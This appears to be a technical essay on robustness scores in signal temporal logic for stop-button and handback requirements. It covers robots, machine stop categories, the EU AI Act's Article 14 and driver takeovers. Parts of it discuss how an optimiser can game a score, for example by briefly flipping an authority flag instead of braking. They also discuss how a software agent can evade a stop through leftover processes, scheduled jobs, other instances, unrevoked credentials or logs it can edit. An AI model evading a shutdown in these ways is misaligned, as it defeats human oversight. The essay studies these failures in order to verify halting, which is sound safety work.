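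The score can also be too cautious about values. Fainekos and Pappas show that its size never exceeds the distance to the nearest signal with the opposite verdict, but can be smaller. For a false formula built only from atoms, "or" and "eventually", the size equals this distance, so the −0.25 for trace C is exact. In other cases the score can depend on how we write the formula. Every speed meets the condition (speed ≤ 0.02 ∨ speed ≥ 0.02), so adding it to the atom with "and" doesn't change the formula's meaning, but it lowers the score of trace A from 0.05 to 0.02. Jakšić, Bartocci and colleagues (2018), in *An Algebraic Framework for Runtime Verification*, avoid this for discrete-time traces by translating the formula into an automaton that accepts the same traces and measuring the distance on the automaton, so that two formulas with the same meaning get the same score.

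### Slow robots and late robots

A robot that stops at 1 s and one that stops at 9.9 s both score +0.05, the same as trace A, because a robot's speed can't fall below zero.

The robustness score can rank robots that miss the deadline in the wrong order. A robot that slows to 0.06 m/s and stays at that speed forever scores −0.01, much better than trace C, although the robot on trace C does stop. A robot that brakes late but hard, is still moving at 0.55 m/s at 10 s, and halts at 10.5 s scores −0.50, twice as bad as trace C, although it is only a quarter as late.

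The score measures the residual speed at the slowest moment of the window, and nothing that happens after 10 s affects it. This is deliberate. Fainekos and Pappas explain that they study robustness to changes in the signal's values, not robustness with respect to the timing constraints. For sampled signals, they compare a recording only with others that have the same timestamps.

The hold formula, F_[0,10] G_[0,5] halted, extends the relevant period to 15 s but doesn't correct the order of the scores. Trace C still scores −0.25, because the robot is moving at 0.30 m/s at 10 s, the latest a hold can start. The creeping robot still scores −0.01.

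### Flags and unlike units

The atom *returned* depends on a flag that is either set or not, so it has no natural margin. Under the definition of distance that Fainekos and Pappas use, the distance between the two settings could be any positive number M. The atom then scores +M when true and −M when false.

The halt-or-return formula, F_[0,10](halted ∨ returned), takes the higher of the halting score and the flag score. Here it is for two values of M:

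| Run | M = 0.1 | M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: stops at 8 s for good | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| D: never stops, person in control from 6 to 7 s | +0.10 | +1.00 |
| C: stops at 12 s | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| Drives at 2 m/s throughout, no handback | −0.10 | −1.00 |

Trace D scores higher than trace A in both columns, and twenty times as high with M = 1, even though the human has authority for only one second and the robot never stops. With M = 0.1, trace C gets the same score as the robot that ignored the request. M would have to be at most 0.05 to prevent a handback from outscoring a standstill, and at least 1.95 to give all the misses different scores.

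We could assign +0.05 to "person" and −1.95 to anything else, and the sign of the score would still be right. But we would then be claiming, without support from the trace, that a one-second handback is exactly as good as a standstill.

The request is also a flag. In G(request → F_[0,10] halted), the implication takes the higher of the deadline's score and the negated score of *request*. With M = 1, a robot that keeps driving at 2 m/s scores −1 instead of −1.95, because the flag keeps the score from falling below −1. Scoring only the deadline part, at the moment of the request, is safer, as in the examples above.

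We can give the handback a margin by measuring how long it lasts, using an atom such as "a person has had control for at least 5 seconds". But that margin is in seconds, so "or" then compares seconds with metres per second. Even a change of unit can alter the result. Suppose the flag is fixed at ±0.5. Trace C scores −0.25 with speeds in m/s. In km/h its speed margin becomes −0.90, so the score becomes the flag's −0.5, which is now the higher of the two.

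"And" and "until" have the same problem, but here the minimum causes it instead of the maximum. If the margin of *safe* in safe U_[0,10] halted is the distance to the forbidden zone in metres, a robot that passes 5 m from the zone before stopping and one that passes 6 cm from it both score 0.05, because the speed margin of 0.05 is the smaller margin in both cases.

The usual remedy is scaling. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, divide each atom's margin by a typical size for the quantity it measures. The divisor is positive, so the sign survives. For the robot, both the halting threshold and the top speed would be defensible divisors:

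| Divisor for the speed margin | Trace A | Trace C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m/s, the halting threshold | +1 | −5 |
| 2 m/s, the top speed | +0.025 | −0.125 |

With a flag of ±1, the first divisor makes traces A and D tie, and the second gives trace D a score forty times trace A's. Neither divisor ranks the creeping robot below trace C on the plain deadline, because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

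In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem of unlike quantities with an automated-car planner that has twelve requirements. The ranges differed so much that they set an upper bound for most of the requirements by hand and left automatic scaling for future work. The planner ranks requirements by priority instead of weighting them, so it compares two plans on the most important requirement and uses the next one only if the plans tie.

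Under strict priorities, a tiny difference in the higher-priority violation can decide which plan wins, so a plan with violations of 3.005 and 100 would beat one with 3.006 and 2. Halder and colleagues therefore sort violations into bands and treat those in the same band as equal, but someone has to choose the bands. Priorities also don't help within a single requirement, such as halt-or-return.

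### Time robustness

Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, proposed measuring robustness in time as well. Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications*, restate the definition. At time t, an atom p has two scores:

- θ⁺(p, t) is the largest τ such that p keeps its truth value throughout [t, t + τ].
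- θ⁻(p, t) is the largest τ such that p keeps its truth value throughout [t − τ, t].

Both get a plus sign if p is true at t and a minus sign if it is false. The rules for "not", "and", "or" and the temporal operators are the same as in space robustness.

The 2021 paper calls θ⁺ *right* time robustness and θ⁻ *left* time robustness. A later paper by the same group swaps the names, because an atom that stays true for a while after t can shift left, that is, happen earlier. To avoid confusion, we can call θ⁺ forward-looking and θ⁻ backward-looking.

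On trace A, *halted* is true from 8 s on. At 10 s it has been true for 2 seconds, so its backward-looking score there is +2. The score is lower at every earlier moment in the window, and "eventually" takes the highest value, so F_[0,10] halted also scores +2. The robot could have halted up to 2 seconds later and still met the deadline.

On trace C, *halted* is false until 12 s. At 10 s, it will stay false for another 2 seconds, which gives a value of −2. At 0 s the value is −12, and the moments in between give values between these two. The forward-looking score is the highest value, −2, which means that the robot missed the deadline by 2 seconds.

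The forward-looking score of trace A depends on how long the recording shows the robot at rest afterwards, and the backward-looking score of trace C depends on how long the robot had been moving before the request. Neither is very useful for judging the deadline. We want the backward-looking score when the robot met the deadline and the forward-looking score when it missed the deadline.

Rodionova and colleagues prove that the sign of either score shows whether the formula is satisfied, but a score of 0 is again inconclusive. For example, a robot that halts at exactly 10 s meets the deadline but has a backward-looking score of 0.

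Here too, the score for the full formula G(request → F_[0,10] halted) reflects the missed deadline less accurately than the score for the deadline part alone. If the request is true only for an instant, its time robustness at that instant is 0. The implication takes the higher of 0 and −2, so trace C scores 0, which doesn't show the miss. Keeping the request true for half a second changes the score only to −0.5, compared with −2 for the deadline part alone.

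### Shifting each atom separately

If the robot's halt and the handback are logged by different clocks, one may appear early and the other late. Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2023), in *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications*, recall their earlier result that each atom may shift by its own amount, up to the size of the score, without changing the verdict, provided all the shifts go in the same direction. The forward-looking score covers shifts to earlier times and the backward-looking score covers shifts to later times, so neither covers a case where one event is early and the other is late.

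Their example of what goes wrong also applies to the robot. The requirement is that at exactly 10 s the robot is halted or a person has control. A person has control from 8 s to 10 s, and the robot is halted from 9 s to 12 s. At 10 s the backward-looking scores are 2 for *returned* and 1 for *halted*, and the forward-looking scores are 0 and 2. "Or" takes the higher value, so the requirement scores 2 in both directions. Yet if the person's control shifts 1 second earlier, to 7 s to 9 s, and the halt shifts 2 seconds later, to 11 s to 14 s, neither *returned* nor *halted* is true at 10 s.

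The *combined* score counts how long an atom keeps its truth value both forward and backward in time. At 10 s that is 0 for *returned* and 1 for *halted*, so the requirement scores 1. Rodionova and colleagues prove that each atom can then shift independently, earlier or later, by up to the size of this score without changing whether the requirement holds. The combined score is never larger in size than either one-directional score.

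The combined score also removes the need to choose a direction according to the verdict. The table gives all four scores for F_[0,10] halted, evaluated at the moment of the request. Each recording runs from 30 s before the request to 60 s after it and starts with the robot moving. Time outside the recording doesn't count. Robots that stop are assumed to reach a complete standstill, but in trace C this happens only after the window.

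| Run | Space (m/s) | Backward-looking (s) | Forward-looking (s) | Combined (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at 1 s for good | +0.05 | +9 | +59 | +9 |
| A: stops at 8 s for good | +0.05 | +2 | +52 | +2 |
| B: stops at 8 s, moves off at 9 s | +0.05 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Stops at 10.5 s for good | −0.50 | −30 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| C: stops at 12 s for good | −0.25 | −30 | −2 | −2 |
| Creeps at 0.06 m/s for ever | −0.01 | −30 | −50 | −30 |
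| Drives at 2 m/s for ever | −1.95 | −30 | −50 | −30 |

For the robots that stop for good, the combined score is the time left before the deadline or the lateness after it, provided the recording starts early enough. If the recording started with the request, trace C would get a combined score of 0, because there would be no data from before 0 s.

Trace B shows that time robustness, like space robustness, can be too conservative. The trace's one-second halt could start 2 seconds later and still begin by the deadline. The score is lower than that because it depends on a single moment in the window, and no moment in the halt is more than a second from the halt's start or end.

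The last two rows have identical time scores. The robot's speed affects these scores only by making *halted* true or false, so creeping at 0.06 m/s counts the same as driving at full speed.

Scores can also tie because "and" takes the minimum. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) points out that violating one subtask can hide success at another. Suppose a robot must halt within 10 s and a person must take control within 20 s. Two robots halt at 12 s, but one hands over at 15 s and the other at 21 s. Both have a forward-looking score of −2, although the first met one deadline and the second met neither. The same happens with repeated requests, since G keeps only the worst score.

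### Averages and mixtures

Akazaki and Hasuo's averaged STL, as Rodionova and colleagues describe it, averages over time intervals and can give a higher score to a system that acts promptly. A plain average of 0.05 − v over the 10 seconds, which is simpler than their operators, also favors an earlier stop, but its score doesn't show whether the robot met the deadline. With steady braking, a robot that stops at 1 s scores about −0.05 and trace A scores about −0.77. Both scores are negative, even though both robots met the deadline. A robot that slows to 0.06 m/s in the first second and then creeps scores about −0.11, which is higher than trace A's score, although the robot never halts.

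For some purposes a negative score on a good run is acceptable. Halder and colleagues require only that a formula be true whenever its score is 0 or more, so that their planner never overlooks a violation. The plain average meets this condition for the deadline, because the average margin can be 0 or more only if the robot was halted at some moment. However, it also gives negative scores to some runs in which the robot met the deadline.

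Averaging across the parts of a formula is harder to defend. Halder and colleagues give the example of two requirements joined by "and", one badly violated at −100 and the other barely satisfied at 0.1. The power mean, a published averaging score, gives −50 for the pair. From that score, a reader can't tell how bad the violation was or which requirement was violated.

Other scores combine space and time. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* describes Donzé and Maler's space-time robustness, which fixes a space margin first and then computes time robustness with the atoms tightened by that margin. If we demand a margin of 0.03 m/s, *halted* becomes "speed ≤ 0.02", and trace A, braking steadily, has about 1.9 seconds to spare instead of 2. This keeps metres per second separate from seconds, but the time score depends on the margin, which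 someone still has to choose.

For each atom, Halder and colleagues instead add the size of the margin to the weighted time for which the atom keeps its truth value. Raising the weight makes the score favour short violations over small ones. If each second of violation on the robot counts as much as 0.005 m/s, and the recording again ends at 60 s, trace C scores −0.25 and the creeping robot −0.26. That order is right, but halving the weight makes it wrong again. The weight converts seconds into metres per second, so choosing it is the same scaling problem as before.

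### Maximising a score

The ties and reversals matter most when a program uses the score to choose what the robot does. A controller that maximises the space robustness of the plain deadline gets no higher score for stopping before 10 s or for staying stopped. If it can't slow the robot to 0.05 m/s in time, it minimises the robot's lowest speed in the window, even if the robot then creeps along instead of stopping at 12 s. Under the halt-or-return formula with M = 1, it gets the highest score by briefly switching the authority flag to "person", as on trace D, whether or not the robot brakes.

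Maximising time robustness makes the robot brake early and hard, so comfort and stability need separate limits. A controller that can't halt the robot within the recording gets no guidance from time robustness, because slowing from 2 m/s to 0.06 m/s leaves the score unchanged. Space robustness does provide guidance in this case.

Test generators instead search for runs with a negative score. Space robustness guides them poorly because every run that ends in a standstill by 10 s gets the same score, +0.05. The backward-looking score falls from 9 to 0.1 as the stop moves from 1 s to 9.9 s, so the search can follow it towards a missed deadline.

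*Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) notes that Donzé and Maler didn't use time robustness for control. Rodionova and colleagues did in 2021, by turning the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Methods that follow the slope of the time robustness score don't work, because small changes in the control inputs can make the score jump.

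In one of their tests, a drone had to stay above an altitude of 20 from step 20 to step 30 and below 10 from step 60 to step 70. The best plan had a forward-looking score of 23 steps. The drone also had to keep its speed within a limit throughout the run, but they imposed this as a fixed constraint and left it out of the score. A requirement that lasts to the end of the recording has no time steps after it, so its forward-looking score is at most 0, and joining it to the others with "and" would have limited the whole mission's score to at most 0 too. A requirement that a robot stay out of a forbidden zone for the entire run also needs to be a fixed constraint.

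The direction of the score also matters. In the 2023 paper, Rodionova and colleagues planned a path for an agent that had to be in one zone at some step from 10 to 14 and in another at some step from 19 to 23. They solved the problem three times, maximising a different time score each time, and then computed the other two scores for each plan:

| Score maximised | Forward-looking (steps) | Backward-looking (steps) | Combined (steps) | Computing time |
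|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.95 s |
| Backward-looking | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4.78 s |
| Combined | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12.36 s |

The first plan stays valid if the agent runs up to 10 steps early, but its score guarantees nothing if the agent is even one step late. Lateness is the usual worry for a stop button, so a designer would be wrong to choose the forward-looking score because it gives the largest number. The combined score covers both errors but takes about four times as long to compute in this example. All three scores cover only shifts of the whole plan or of whole atoms. An agent that pauses halfway stretches its plan instead of shifting it, and Rodionova and colleagues refer to other work for that case.

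### Comparing the scores in a driving planner

Halder and colleagues compared eleven scores, including space robustness, the time scores, several averaging scores and their own mixture. In the first test, a car had to pass a broken-down vehicle and otherwise stay in its 6 m wide lane. They drew 21 possible paths by hand at each of two moments of the manoeuvre and scored every path for staying in the lane. A planner can't choose between manoeuvres that get the same score.

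At the second moment, space robustness gave the same value to 11 of the 21 paths, all of which turned back towards the lane. Staying in the lane is an "always" requirement, so its score is that of the worst moment, and turning back can't raise a car's score above that of its present position outside the lane. The combined time score did worse, because it couldn't separate the seven paths that stayed in the lane at the first moment and separated only the three that returned completely to the lane at the second. The power mean, a score based on the duration and severity of the violation, and the researchers' own mixture distinguished the paths at both moments.

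In the second test, the planner drove a simulated car through a busy intersection while an ambulance approached from behind, replanning 70 times. With the combined time score, the car left the road and didn't return. With the other scores shown, it moved aside for the ambulance and then returned to its lane. The mixture adds little computing time. Over 1,750 traffic scenes, scoring the lane requirement took 1.64 microseconds per path with the mixture and 0.87 with space robustness, and the planner's total time per step rose from 355 to 377 milliseconds.

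This is weak evidence that the mixture is a general remedy. The researchers designed the mixture, drew the 21 paths, and set the weight to 15 for every atom. They also tested a lane requirement, which is scored at the worst moment of its window, while a deadline is scored at the best. With a deadline, the ties in space robustness are therefore among the robots that stop in time, and the experiment didn't test whether the mixture would rank those robots sensibly.

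## What must be observed before a system counts as halted?

The verdicts and scores so far take *halted* to mean that the robot's speed is at most 0.05 m/s. But what a formula requires depends on how the engineer defines its atoms. If *halted* is defined as "the robot has confirmed that it will stop", the plain deadline G(request → F_[0,10] halted) requires only a confirmation in time, and a robot can satisfy it while still moving at full speed.

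### Four events after a stop request

Suppose the robot is pushing a cart that isn't attached to it. Someone presses the stop button at 0 s, and four events follow that people might call "halting":

| Event | Trace A | Trace C |
|---|---|---|
| The console issues the stop command | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| The robot acknowledges the command | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| The robot slows to 0.05 m/s | 8 s | 12 s |
| The cart comes to rest | 13 s | 14 s |

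On trace A, every event except the cart coming to rest happens within the 10-second deadline. On trace C, only the command and the acknowledgement do. The plain deadline is therefore true on both traces if *halted* stands for the command or the acknowledgement, and false on both if it stands for the cart at rest. If *halted* is defined by the robot's own speed, the deadline is true on A and false on C.

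The events don't always come in this order. A robot that loses power can halt without acknowledging anything, so a deadline for one event doesn't cover the others. Each event that matters needs its own:

F_[0,0.5] acknowledged ∧ F_[0,10] halted ∧ F_[0,15] clear

Here *clear* is true when nothing that the robot set in motion is still moving. The acknowledgement deadline serves as a warning, since a missing reply at 0.5 s leaves a person 9.5 s to try something else. Braking may not be enough to meet the deadline for *clear*, because it doesn't slow a cart that has already rolled away. The designer would have to attach the cart or lower the robot's speed.

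### Stop categories for machines

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three *stop categories* in clause 9.2.2, according to the motor maker JVL. The categories differ in what happens to the power supply of the *actuators*, which are the motors and other parts that produce movement. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes the categories for a robot arm. In the table, *off* is true when the actuators have no power, and *still* is true when every moving part is at rest.

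| Category | What the controller does | State at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removes the power at once | off ∧ still |
| 1 | Brings the machine to a stop under power, then removes the power | off ∧ still |
| 2 | Brings the machine to a stop and keeps the power on | ¬off ∧ still |

Categories 0 and 1 end in the same state, so a formula can only distinguish them by the order of events. For a category 1 stop that takes at most 10 seconds in all, we can write

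G(request → (¬off U_[0,9] (still ∧ F_[0,1](still ∧ off))))

The power must stay on until the machine is still, which must happen within 9 s of the request. Within one more second, the machine must be still with the power off. A category 0 stop of a moving machine violates this formula because the power goes off before the machine is still.

A machine can coast after its power is cut, so *off* alone does not show that it has halted, even though a power switch is easier to log than movement. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the machine's zone of operation while it coasts down. An arm in a category 0 stop can also leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, because each joint brakes as fast as it can.

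In a category 1 stop, the power should go off only after the machine has stopped, but some controllers cut it on a timer. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a page from the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, describes a category 1 stop in which the drives lose power after about 1 second. ManualsLib's *Glossaries*, from another robot's manual, describes one in which the power goes off after one second or once the robot stands still. If a heavily loaded arm needs 1.3 s to stop and the timer runs out at 1 s, *off* becomes true 0.3 s before the arm has stopped.

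In a category 2 stop, *off* never becomes true, and the motors can move the machine again at any moment. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, calls this a "monitored standstill" in its technical manual. Any movement in the safeguarded space triggers an immediate stop, and the robot may resume by itself once the system establishes that no workers are there. An atom for this kind of halt should include the monitoring, as in ¬off ∧ still ∧ monitored.

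Sources differ on when a category 2 stop is acceptable. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the manufacturer wenglor, rules it out when there is danger and allows it only for changes of operating mode. OSHA describes it as a response to someone entering the robot's area, provided other protective measures are also in use.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 according to AIplusInfo, draws similar distinctions. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to the actuators, which gives off ∧ still. If power must stay on for operational reasons, the stop condition must be "monitored and maintained". An emergency stop must end the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". That wording gives no value for T, so the engineer must derive one from another source, such as the time a person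 needs to walk from the gate to the moving parts.

Two more of its rules affect the formula. The stop controls must also stop related equipment that may be dangerous if it keeps running, so *still* may have to cover the conveyor that feeds the robot. Releasing the emergency stop must only permit a restart, not cause one, so the weak-until formula for staying halted should end with *restart* instead of *release*.

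### How slow, and for how long?

Speed sensors rarely read exactly zero, so *still* needs a threshold, which here is 0.05 m/s. OSHA's "reduced speed" for programming a robot with a person nearby is five times that, at 250 mm/s, which is too fast to count as a halt. But even at 0.05 m/s, a robot moves 25 cm during a 5-second hold, enough to pin someone's foot against a shelf, and 180 m in an hour. A lower threshold allows less movement, but if it is too low, sensor noise makes the atom flicker between true and false.

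Distance can be a better measure. Let d be the largest distance between any two positions of the robot during the last second, and let *halted* mean d ≤ 0.01 m. STL atoms can't compare a signal with its own earlier values, so a separate program has to compute d and add it to the trace. A robot that creeps at 0.04 m/s moves 4 cm every second and no longer counts as halted. A robot that brakes hard and reverses doesn't count either, although its speed passes through zero. The disadvantage is that the atom becomes true later, at about 8.9 s instead of 8 s if the robot on trace A brakes steadily to a complete standstill.

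The holding time H should be longer than any pause after which the system might start again by itself. If the robot's planner retries a blocked route after 8 s, a paused robot can meet a 5 s holding time and then drive off.

### Building the atom for a software agent

A software agent has no speed to measure. Suppose an agent built on a language model maintains a company's servers. It calls the model to choose each step and calls tools to carry it out. Someone presses "stop" at 0 s. We can build *halted* from six conditions, each of which then becomes true at the time shown and stays true:

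| Condition | True from | Log that shows it | Who writes the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model calls | 1 s | Requests to the model | The model's provider |
| No tool calls in flight | 4 s | Start and end of each call | The gateway that passes calls to the tools |
| No child processes | 6 s | Start and end of each process | The operating system of each machine |
| No scheduled jobs | 9 s | Jobs added, run and cancelled | The scheduler |
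| No other instances on the same task | 12 s | Agents started and stopped | The program that launches the agents |
| No valid credentials | 300 s | Access granted, revoked and expired | The company's identity service |

If we join only the first four conditions with "and", *halted* becomes true at 9 s and the agent meets a 10-second deadline. Adding the condition on other instances delays this to 12 s, so the agent misses the deadline.

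Without new model calls, the agent can't choose another step, but a tool may still be carrying out an earlier one. That call appears in the gateway's log with a start and no end. A tool call can also end immediately but leave behind a *child process*, a program the agent started that keeps running in the background. A job scheduled for 2 a.m. isn't running yet when someone presses "stop" in the afternoon. No reasonable holding time would reveal it, so the monitor has to read the scheduler's list of jobs.

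Other instances of an agent must be defined as well as logged. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, on an incident with about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes. In such a case, "the agent has halted" means little until someone defines which processes belong to the agent. The program that launches agents has a record only of those it launched, so if one agent starts another with a copied access key, the new instance may appear only in the provider's log.

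Credentials play roughly the part that power plays in a machine. Revoking them doesn't end a process that is already running, but it prevents the process from using any service that checks them. By analogy with the stop categories, an operator has three options:

- Revoke the credentials and kill every process at once, which may leave a database half updated (category 0).
- Let the current tool calls finish, then revoke the credentials (category 1).
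- Pause the agent with its credentials still valid (category 2).

Credentials come last in the table because revocation often takes time to take effect. The identity service may revoke the agent's access at 2 s, while the services the agent uses keep accepting a previously issued access token until it expires at 300 s. This condition can meet a 10-second deadline only if the services check for revocation at every call or the tokens expire within seconds.

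The agent must not be able to write or delete entries in any of these logs. If it can, the atom records the agent's own report, much like an acknowledgement. As with the robot, an empty log is evidence of a halt only if heartbeats show that the logger is still working.

Someone outside the company that runs the agent may have none of these logs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, finds that most developers share little information about safety. According to *Further Details* on the project's website, browser agents run with limited intervention during a task. A customer who presses "stop" may see only the word "stopped", which could mean any of the conditions in the table, or only that the system acknowledged the request.

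### When the atom is only a proxy

Most atoms are *proxies*, which record something easier to observe than the condition we care about. Let p be the observed atom and r the real condition.

- If p implies r at every moment, a satisfied deadline formula is informative. When F_[0,10] p is true, there is a moment in the window at which p holds, and r holds at that moment too.
- If r implies p at every moment, a violation is informative. When F_[0,10] p is false, p fails throughout the window, so r does too.

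The same reasoning covers the hold formula and the until formula (b), because neither of them negates *halted*.

If the proxy p is weaker than r, meaning that r implies p but not the reverse, a run that should fail can pass. Suppose r is "off and still" and p is only "off". A robot that cuts its power at 9 s and coasts until 11 s satisfies F_[0,10] off but misses the 10 s deadline. If the power had stayed on for all 10 seconds, the formula would have been false, which would have proved a miss.

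A proxy p that implies r, but isn't implied by r, can raise a false alarm. Suppose r is *still* and p is "the parking brake is locked", where the brake locks only after the robot has stood still for 3 s. If the robot comes to rest at 8 s, the brake locks at 11 s, so F_[0,10] locked is false even though the robot met its deadline. If the robot comes to rest at 5 s, the brake locks at 8 s, so the formula is true, which proves that the robot stopped in time.

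Wheel speed can wrongly indicate that a robot has halted or that it is still moving. Locked wheels may slide across a wet floor, so the wheel sensor reads zero while the robot moves, and a robot stuck against a kerb may spin its wheels without moving. A check based on wheel speed alone therefore can't prove whether the robot halted. Engineers can look for such cases by adding a more reliable sensor during tests, such as an overhead camera, and evaluating G(p → r) and G(r → p) on the recordings, where p means that the wheel sensor reads zero and r means that the robot is at rest. Passing these tests doesn't show that the implications hold under faults the tests didn't produce.

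When no single proxy is good enough, we can use two. If the speed sensor is wrong by at most 0.02 m/s, a reading of 0.03 or less implies that the true speed is at most 0.05, which in turn implies a reading of 0.07 or less:

| Lowest reading in the 10 seconds | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 0.03 m/s or less | Met |
| More than 0.03 m/s, up to 0.07 m/s | Undecided |
| More than 0.07 m/s | Missed |

For *request*, the directions are reversed, because it stands in the "if" part of the formula:

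| | A satisfied formula is informative if | A violation is informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy for *halted* | the proxy implies a real halt | a real halt implies the proxy |
| Proxy for *request* | a real request implies the proxy | the proxy implies a real request |

For example, suppose a log omits some button presses but contains no false ones, and the atom for *halted* is exact. A violation found in the log is then a real violation, but satisfaction on the log doesn't show that the system met the requirement, because the system may have failed to halt in time after an unrecorded press. Formulas that contain both *halted* and ¬*halted*, such as the strict version in which only the first halt can count, need a separate proxy for each. For satisfaction to be informative, the proxy for *halted* must be true only when the system has really halted, and the atom under the negation must be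 true whenever it has.

Each condition added to the software agent's atom makes it harder to satisfy, so a satisfied formula is stronger evidence that the agent halted, but a violation is weaker evidence that it kept acting. With all six conditions, an agent that did nothing after 4 s still misses the 10-second deadline if one of its tokens is valid until 300 s. Meeting all six still doesn't guarantee a halt, since the agent may have left a process on a machine that nobody is monitoring.

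### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under point 4(e) of the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the people overseeing such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it. They must have a "stop" button or an equivalent that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state".

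As a formula, the stop requirement is roughly

G(request → F(halted ∧ safe_state))

The article sets no time limit, so the F operator has no bound and, read literally, no finite log could violate the formula. A regulator is unlikely to accept that reading, because the article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" and that the oversight measures match the risks. These requirements are a reason to choose a short T for a dangerous system, but they don't specify its value.

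The article also doesn't specify what an observer could measure to establish that the system has halted or that its state is safe. It requires both at the same moment, but the two can conflict. Cutting the power to a robot arm may make it drop its load, which the Machinery Regulation forbids, and killing a software agent during an update may corrupt the data. Point 4(d) covers overriding or reversing the system's output, which suggests that a halt under 4(e) needn't undo what the system has already done.

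The obligation concerns how the provider designs the system, so a log in which nobody pressed the button is not evidence of compliance, even though it vacuously satisfies the formula.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III of the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

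The same regulation moved machinery to a part of the Act where Article 14 does not apply directly. A warehouse robot that is high-risk only as machinery will instead come under new requirements in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must write these requirements to reflect the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

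## What must be observed before control counts as returned?

So far the atom *returned* has depended on an authority flag being set to "person". But software can set that flag while the person is looking elsewhere or holding a joystick that isn't connected. As with *halted*, several events could count as *returned*, and they can be many seconds apart.

### Five events in one handback

Suppose a warehouse robot must hand control to its supervisor within 10 seconds of a request. The supervisor watches the robot's camera feed on a screen and drives the robot with a joystick. The request comes at 0 s.

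| *returned* stands for | First true at | Deadline of 10 s | Deadline of 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot offers control | 0.2 s | Met | Met |
| The supervisor looks at the screen | 1.5 s | Met | Met |
| The supervisor moves the joystick | 6.0 s | Met | Missed |
| The flag changes to "person" | 6.1 s | Met | Missed |
| The supervisor holds the robot within 20 cm of the aisle's centre line | 13.0 s | Missed | Missed |

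Every row uses the formula G(request → F_[0,T] returned). An offer of control is the weakest of the five conditions, because the robot can make one when nobody is there to accept it.

The order of the joystick movement and the flag depends on the design. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 6,206 takeovers on real roads, in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Where the driver braked or steered, that action began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases. The median lead was only 0.08 s, so the choice between the two events will rarely affect whether a 10-second deadline is met. But a formula that requires the flag to change before the first input would fail on most of these takeovers. A driver can also cancel the system with a button, which changes the flag without any braking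 or steering.

Suppose the supervisor looks at the screen from 1.5 s to 2.5 s, turns to a phone, and looks back at 5.5 s. The first glance is enough to make F_[0,10] attentive true, even though the supervisor then looks away. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024) describes drivers of an automated car who looked at the road after the takeover request, went back to texting, and only later took control. The study therefore measured the time to the first look and the time to switching off the automation separately. For the robot, we can write F_[0,10](attentive ∧ input), which is first satisfied at 6.0 s. Eye tracking still doesn't show whether the supervisor has understood what is on the screen.

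### When does takeover time end?

Researchers who study drivers call the delay between a request and the driver's response *takeover time*, but they disagree about what ends it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on the subject, reports that ISO 21959 ends takeover time at "the start of manual driving". Some researchers take this to mean the first sign that the driver is physically ready to drive, such as hands on the wheel, while others take it to mean the first conscious input. Liang and colleagues adopt the second reading and say that studies usually detect this input when the steering angle passes 2 degrees or the brake pedal passes 10% of its travel. A vocabulary from the British standards body, BSI (2023), ends takeover time at a "significant intentional intervention", which can be using a switch to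 turn the automation off.

Say that a driver puts both hands on the wheel 1.4 s after the request, presses the "off" switch at 2.0 s and turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees at 2.9 s:

| Definition | Event that ends takeover time | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21959, read as readiness | Hands on the wheel | 1.4 s |
| BSI | "Off" switch pressed | 2.0 s |
| ISO 21959, read as conscious input | Steering past 2 degrees | 2.9 s |

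None of these events proves that the automation has released control. ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (part 1, first edition, 2018) treats the driver's intervention as a *request* for manual control. The system may respond at once or wait, for instance until conditions are safe for manual driving. If the car in the example waits 3 s after the "off" switch, the driver has a takeover time of 2.0 s by BSI's definition but gets control at 5.0 s. A handback formula therefore needs an atom for the system's release of control as well as one for the driver's intervention.

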